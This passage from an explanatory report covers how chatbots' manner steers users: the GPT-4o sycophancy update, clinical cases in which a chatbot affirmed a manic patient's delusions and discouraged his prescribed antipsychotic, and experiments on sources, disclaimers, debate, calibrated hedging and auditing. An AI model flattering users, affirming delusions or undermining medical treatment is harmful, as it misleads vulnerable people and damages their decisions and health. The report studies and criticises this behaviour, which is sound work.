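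During this kind of training, a model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In what it calls an "early assessment", OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

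The case is weak evidence that the ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI made several changes at once and neither account reports results from training the model without the new signal. By Klenk's test, a company would be manipulating its users if it chose a chatbot's manner purely by thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's training also rewarded correct and helpful answers, so it is unclear whether this case counts as manipulation under that test.

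The case is better evidence about how companies test a chatbot's manner. Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It went with the users' approval and released a model that it judged unacceptable within days. Approval had also been a weak test in Masters and colleagues' study, where drivers preferred the two agents that misled them most.

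User feedback, which OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, also helped reveal the problem. People may like a flattering reply when they rate it but tire of flattery after a couple of days. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help detect praise that becomes annoying but may not detect errors that people never notice, or that they forgive as Rhonda did. OpenAI's accounts contain no data on users' decisions, so we don't know how many people followed bad advice because of the update.

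### Clinical reports

Doctors have described patients whose delusions developed or grew stronger during long conversations with chatbots. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, propose that a chatbot's settings affect how much weight users give to its statements. They think such delusions are rare and milder changes in belief are more common, though nobody has measured how rare the delusions are.

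| Setting | Proposed effect on users |
|---|---|
| Warm, agreeable manner | They give its statements more weight and become attached to it |
| Memory of earlier conversations | The same themes return and develop, and the chatbot seems more reliable |
| Warm, natural voice | They feel that someone is present, especially if they are lonely or distressed |
| Fast replies | They talk for longer and have less time to look elsewhere |
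| Measured disagreement and stated uncertainty | Their convictions grow more slowly |

Small differences in how much each reply sways a user might matter over a long conversation. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that he has made a great discovery, and a chatbot agrees with him ten times. If each reply multiplies his odds by 1.2, his confidence rises to 61%. If a warm manner makes the replies seem more reliable and the factor is 1.5, it rises to 94%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, his confidence should still be 20%.

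These effects are hypotheses. Morrin and colleagues point out that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of a developing delusion rather than its cause, since a frightened or elated person may turn to a chatbot at night for reassurance. *Technological folie à deux* reports a simulation in which paranoia grew as a chatbot talked to a simulated user. The simulation shows how such a loop could work, but it involved no patients.

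*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes the most detailed case. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history went to hospital after taking several drugs and then sleeping about five hours over six nights. He believed his brain had been perfected. He later gave the doctors a transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o.

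The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it mostly affirmed his beliefs, played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug the hospital had prescribed. When he asked whether its answers were correct, it said they were, citing both "real psychological science" and "a deep care for you". That reply combined an appeal to authority with warmth, and the stakes were far higher than in any of the experiments.

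This is also one of the few observations in which experts could judge the advice. The patient refused the drug and said the chatbot had influenced him. But he refused it again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, so he might have refused it the first time without the chatbot's encouragement. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. His recovery doesn't show which was responsible, because he stopped taking psychedelics, slept and received treatment in the same period.

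The patient's own account fits the older theories of trust better than Sal's does. He had used AI successfully at home and at work for several years and came to see it as a source he could trust. That success with ordinary tasks may have led him to believe it on a subject where it was unreliable.

Such cases can't show how often chatbots cause this kind of harm. Shah and Morrin cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate comes from an automated analysis that has not been peer reviewed. Even if it is accurate, many of those people would have been ill without a chatbot.

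Researchers could test the proposed effects on ordinary users over a longer period. Morrin and colleagues describe a randomised trial that varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour and followed its users over time. Companies already run simpler comparisons whenever they try out a new version on some of their users. OpenAI did this in April 2025, but it looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use. If it had also asked consenting users in both groups questions with known answers, it could have found out whether the new, flattering version led people to accept more mistakes.

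## Tests of ways to inform without steering

Most remedies that researchers have tested make people follow an AI less often, whether it is right or wrong. That reduces overreliance, but people lose some of the benefit of good advice and may get no better at telling it from bad advice. Links to accurate sources have worked better than most other remedies.

### A button for checking the answer

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. For some people the assistant was highly conversational, and for others it was more impersonal. The researchers also varied how people could check the answer:

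- They had no way to check it.
- A small icon warned them that the information might be wrong.
- They had to click a button that checked the answer before they could continue.
- They could click the same kind of button if they wanted to.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was conversational. The warning icon alone wasn't enough to counter this. According to the university's account, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click it did.

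People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical than those who didn't, so their lower trust may not all be due to the check. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to use it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether either button helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them doubt every answer.

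An optional check also helps only the people who use it. Suppose 60% of people believe a false claim, and checking would reduce this to 30%. If only half the people check, 45% still believe the claim. A compulsory check would reduce this to 30%, but users would have to click on every answer, including the right ones, and might soon click without reading.

It is less clear why the conversational manner worked. In the journal abstract, Liao and Sundar say that it suppressed a negative version of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. In their earlier conference abstract, which describes the same design and number of people, they say instead that it made users feel that someone was present. Both explanations could be true, but the effect on credibility is better supported than either because it appears in both abstracts.

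Checking is harder when people have to find the evidence themselves. In the search experiment by Yazan and colleagues, visiting ordinary websites had no detectable relationship with accuracy. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a species of mosquito.

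Yazan and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong ($p = 0.012$) and weren't detectably worse when it was right. A good remedy would produce the same pattern. By contrast, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. But the researchers didn't teach anyone about chatbots, so the knowledgeable participants may have differed in other ways, and a course might not have the same effect.

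### Sources and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave them an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

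| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong without help, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Adding sources to a bare answer made people follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often, which improved discrimination by about 16 points ($p = 0.002$). Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers.

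Whether adding an explanation to the sources improves people's accuracy still depends on how often the system is right. Adding one made people follow right answers 6.5 percentage points more often and wrong answers 8.7 points more often. If those figures held for other systems, an explanation would improve accuracy only when the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Many systems are, so a provider could justify giving explanations as well as sources, even though people would catch fewer errors.

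When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources made people take about 11 seconds longer on right answers and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones. Wrong answers probably took longer because some people found that the links contradicted Theta and had to decide which to believe.

Participants opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where links were available. Opening links could still explain every case in which someone changed their mind about a wrong answer. For that to be true, about a third of those who opened a link would have had to reject a wrong answer they would otherwise have accepted, which is plausible. Other participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links. Irrelevant links might have persuaded them just as well. Theta's links were real and mostly accurate, so the experiment shows the benefit of good sources and doesn't show that any scholarly-looking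 citation would help.

People may ignore a chatbot's links when they can search freely. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only about 1% of visits to ordinary websites were to pages the chatbot had linked to.

Contradictions in an explanation can also warn people that an answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People relied less on the self-contradictory explanations than on the consistent explanations for wrong answers.

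The researchers didn't randomly assign the contradictions, which all came from three questions, so something else about those questions could have made people doubt the answers. A developer also can't add contradictions only to wrong answers without already knowing which are wrong. The result is more useful as a warning that if a company trains its model to write smoother explanations without improving the answers, users may lose one of the few signs of error they can see for themselves.

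Asking the chatbot to explain itself again seems to help less, although the evidence comes from a tiny sample. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

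It would be much cheaper to warn people than to supply evidence. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested warnings on 400 people, who answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Everyone gave a first answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was often wrong. One group saw ordinary advice, and the other three saw it with one change:

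- A disclaimer at the end reminded them to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words that the system labelled as uncertain.
- The advice gave the reasoning but left out the answer, so people had to work it out.

The disclaimer worked best. On the logic questions, people who saw it followed right advice more and wrong advice less than the ordinary group did. The other two changes made people better at keeping a right answer, or at least at refusing wrong advice, but people also tended to follow right advice less, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. On the jars, no change improved people's reliance overall.

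The disclaimer's success is surprising, given that the icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment had so little effect. The disclaimer was part of the advice and came after people had worked on the problem, which may have made it harder to ignore. The result could also be due to chance, as it was the only clear success among three remedies and two tasks. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer, and their participants saw it only four times. That doubt seems reasonable, since expressions of uncertainty in Biswas and Lin's logs made little difference to how often users questioned an answer.

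The highlighting marked particular words to which the model had given a low probability (below about 61% for pink and 37% for red), but a word can be hard to predict without being doubtful. A model choosing between "large" and "big" may give neither a high probability, though the sentence is true either way. A false date that appears often in the training data might get no highlighting. People would have to know this to use the colours well, and Bo and colleagues didn't tell them how the system chose the words.

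#### A misleading ratio

Bo and colleagues' overall measure of good reliance is the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice. This ratio can be misleading if both rates fall. For example, a warning might reduce the rate for good advice from 60% to 30% and the rate for bad advice from 30% to 10%. The ratio would rise from 2 to 3, but the gap between the rates would shrink from 30 percentage points to 20, and people would reject most of the good advice. The disclaimer's result on the logic questions doesn't have this problem because both kinds of error became less common. Other studies that use the ratio should also report the two rates.

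None of the changes made a significant difference to final accuracy. On the logic questions, people got 36.0% right on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have got 62.1% right. They also tended to gain more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one, so asking them how sure they felt wouldn't have identified the mistakes.

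### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs try to make people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) is an influential early test of these "cognitive forcing functions". In one design, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. In others, they had to wait for the recommendation or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did.

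However, people liked the designs less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. This is a problem for companies, because the users who most need the designs may benefit least and be the first to switch them off. Even if people overrely on advice less, that doesn't show they were better at telling good advice from bad, since they could just be more reluctant to follow any advice.

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the advice that left out the answer works on a similar principle and illustrates that risk. People had to finish a calculation or work out which option an argument supported. They were better at resisting bad advice but needed significantly more time. In the jar task, they also made less use of good advice, by a measure that counted any movement towards the AI's estimate as reliance. Some may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

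Asking people for their own answer before they see advice is one way to limit steering, though it is now so common in experiments that it is easily overlooked as a remedy. It clearly isn't sufficient. Bo and colleagues asked everyone for a first answer, and so did González-Oliveras and colleagues, whose students still usually abandoned correct answers when the robot argued against them. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the extra step helped.

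### Giving the case for each option

An AI system could also present the evidence for and against each option, without recommending one, and leave the person to choose. Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). A doctor considering two diagnoses could ask what supports and what undermines each.

Making the best honest case for each option suits choices between defensible options, such as the choice of method where Anthropic's coding agent swayed specialists. The agent would presumably have had less influence if it had argued for both methods this way. The approach is less suitable when one option is plainly wrong, as with the fake email.

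In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether factual claims were true, with help from ChatGPT or from Wikipedia passages. As Yazan and colleagues summarise the results, people were faster with ChatGPT's help and about as accurate overall, but less accurate when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues then had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This two-sided explanation reduced overreliance, but people still did no better than those who read the Wikipedia passages.

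#### Two models that argue with each other

In a debate, each side can also attack the other's argument. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Early results were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer, with a round of counterarguments. People did about as well with the arguments as without them.

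Later trials went better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked human judges to answer questions about a story they couldn't read in full. Human debaters who had the text argued for opposing answers. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% in a baseline without the debate.

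The debaters in these later trials could quote the hidden text, and judges could trust that the quotations were genuine. This made judging similar to checking a source, which may be why debate worked. It fits the view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. When two models argue about a medical forecast and neither offers anything the listener can check, she may choose the better speaker. A debate also takes at least twice as long to read. These trials guaranteed that one side was right, but two copies of the same chatbot could both defend wrong answers.

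### Matching the wording to the reliability

These remedies would be less necessary if an AI sounded sure only when it was likely to be right. To test whether it does, researchers first turn its wording into numbers by asking people, for example, how likely an answer that begins "It's probably..." is to be right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups by how confident they sound, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

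$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of answers, $\text{acc}$ is the share of those answers that are right and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. In this invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers in two kinds of wording.

| Wording | How likely readers think it is | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's certainly..." | 95% | 60 | 45 (75%) |
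| "It's probably..." | 70% | 40 | 24 (60%) |

The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.16$. The chatbot sounds 16 points too confident on average.

A chatbot's wording can have a low calibration error and still not help readers tell which answers to check. The chatbot was right 69 times in 100, so its calibration error would be zero if it introduced every answer with "There's a 69% chance that...". Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using a score called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The wording in the table scores about 0.58, and the uniform 69% scores exactly 0.5.

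#### How well models do it

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to a range of models. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly answered about 20% of a hard set of factual questions, with a calibration error of 0.48. Instructing it to hedge when unsure reduced the error to 0.34 and raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81. On an easier set, where it got nearly 60% right, the same instruction helped only a little, and the model's AUROC of 0.60 was not far above chance. Tao and colleagues also improved both measures in another small model by training it on suitably hedged answers.

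The conversion from words to numbers is less reliable than these decimals suggest. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of how confident different sentences sounded, then discarded those too far from the average for the intended level of confidence, which left 12,762. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have come from readers who understood a phrase differently, so a model could match the average reader perfectly and still mislead many individuals.

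Some researchers test whether a model's wording matches its confidence rather than its accuracy. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) estimated confidence by asking a model the same question 20 more times and counting how often the new answers agreed with the first. Across 16 models, the wording mostly failed to reflect this confidence. Prompts that told models to think about their confidence improved the match by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons.

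A faithful tone matches the model's confidence, but it can still mislead the reader. A model that repeats the same mistake 20 times counts as fully confident, so a decisive tone would be faithful even though the answer is wrong. Liu, Yona and colleagues found that existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy could make the wording less faithful. A tone that matches accuracy is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer.

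Readers might cope with a model that used hedges in its own way, as long as it was consistent, because they could learn that its "perhaps" means 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given phrase, then used that figure to predict its confidence in new answers. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 points on questions of the same kind and by 26 points on other kinds. A user who had learned what GPT-5's "perhaps" meant in geography could therefore misjudge it in another subject.

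Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A reader may learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

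Models can misdescribe uncertainty even when they don't have to judge their own confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of an imaginary forecasting system and asked them to describe how likely an event was and how certain the forecast was. The models chose from fixed lists of seven phrases, such as "very likely" and "highly uncertain". They mostly gave the same description each time they saw the same data, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Supplying the key statistics directly didn't solve the problem.

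The result for certainty may understate the models' ability. The scoring penalised models that left any of the seven phrases unused, but even the vaguest forecasts in the test were fairly precise, with a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might never have called one "completely uncertain". Most of the nine models were also small, although the group included GPT-5.4, a large commercial model from OpenAI.

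A developer who has a reliable probability therefore has little reason to let a language model choose the words. A fixed table that always turns 90% into "very likely" would be consistent, and printing the number beside the phrase would help readers who interpret the phrase differently. This still has to be tested on people, because the studies of models measure only whether the wording is better. A better-calibrated hedge doesn't help if readers ignore it or, as they do with low stated confidence, reject right answers along with wrong ones.

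### How to audit an explanation

A company or regulator can test whether a delivery steers people by holding the content fixed, varying the delivery, and comparing how often people follow right and wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues' experiment, which compared neutral and persuasive explanations of the same cases, is a useful model for most of this. They used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three prompts, because changing the style occasionally changed the prediction. An audit should also check that the explanations match in content, since those in the experiment differed in content as well as style.

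1. Collect cases with known answers, including plenty of the system's real mistakes. Give every participant the same number of right and wrong ones.
2. Write down every claim in the explanation, including how certain it is. Produce each version from that list, and have people who don't know the purpose of the audit confirm that the versions make the same claims.
3. Randomly assign each person to one version. Include a group that sees the bare answer, because a plain explanation can be persuasive too.
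4. Ask for a first answer, show the advice, and ask for a final answer. Record decisions as well as ratings of trust.
5. Compare the follow rates for right and wrong answers separately, then calculate discrimination.
6. Work out the effect on correct decisions at the system's real accuracy, and weigh the harm of each kind of mistake.

Suppose the energy company from the earlier example tests its assistant's warm, confident voice against a plain one, using the same words for both. The following numbers are invented. The company recruits 400 people and assigns half to each voice. Each person chooses tariffs for ten households, and the assistant recommends the right tariff for five and the wrong one for the other five.

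| | Plain voice | Warm voice | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 1,000) | 700 | 760 | +6 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 1,000) | 400 | 520 | +12 |
| Discrimination, in points | 30 | 24 | −6 |

The warm voice makes people follow both correct and wrong recommendations more often, and the effect is twice as large for the wrong ones. If the assistant is right 80% of the time in real use, the voice adds 4.8 correct decisions per 100 and removes 2.4, so the company could still truthfully say that the voice improves decisions. Below an accuracy of about 67%, it would do more harm than good. The company should therefore publish the follow rates for both correct and wrong recommendations.

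Even 400 people are barely enough for this audit. If we treat each decision as independent, the margin of error on the change in discrimination is about 6 points either way, so the true drop could be anywhere from almost zero to 12 points. The rise in how often people follow wrong recommendations is much clearer. An auditor should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter and recruit enough people to detect it. Otherwise, a company could run a small audit, find no significant difference and declare the voice harmless.

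The company needs a second group to test whether the voice is calibrated, because half of the recommendations the first group hears are wrong, far more than in real use. The second group should hear right and wrong recommendations in their usual proportions and estimate how likely each is to be right. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and listeners estimate 80% with the plain voice but 92% with the warm one, the warm voice leads them to overestimate its accuracy by 12 points. The company should repeat both tests after some weeks of use, when people have had time to get used to the voice, and after any retraining that could change the answers.

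This audit would miss any fact that both the plain and warm versions leave out, such as that the variable tariff is usually cheaper in summer. An auditor can test for such omissions by giving a third group the plain version with the strongest fact against the recommendation added. If people then reject many more of the wrong recommendations and only a few more of the right ones, the original explanation was biased in its content.
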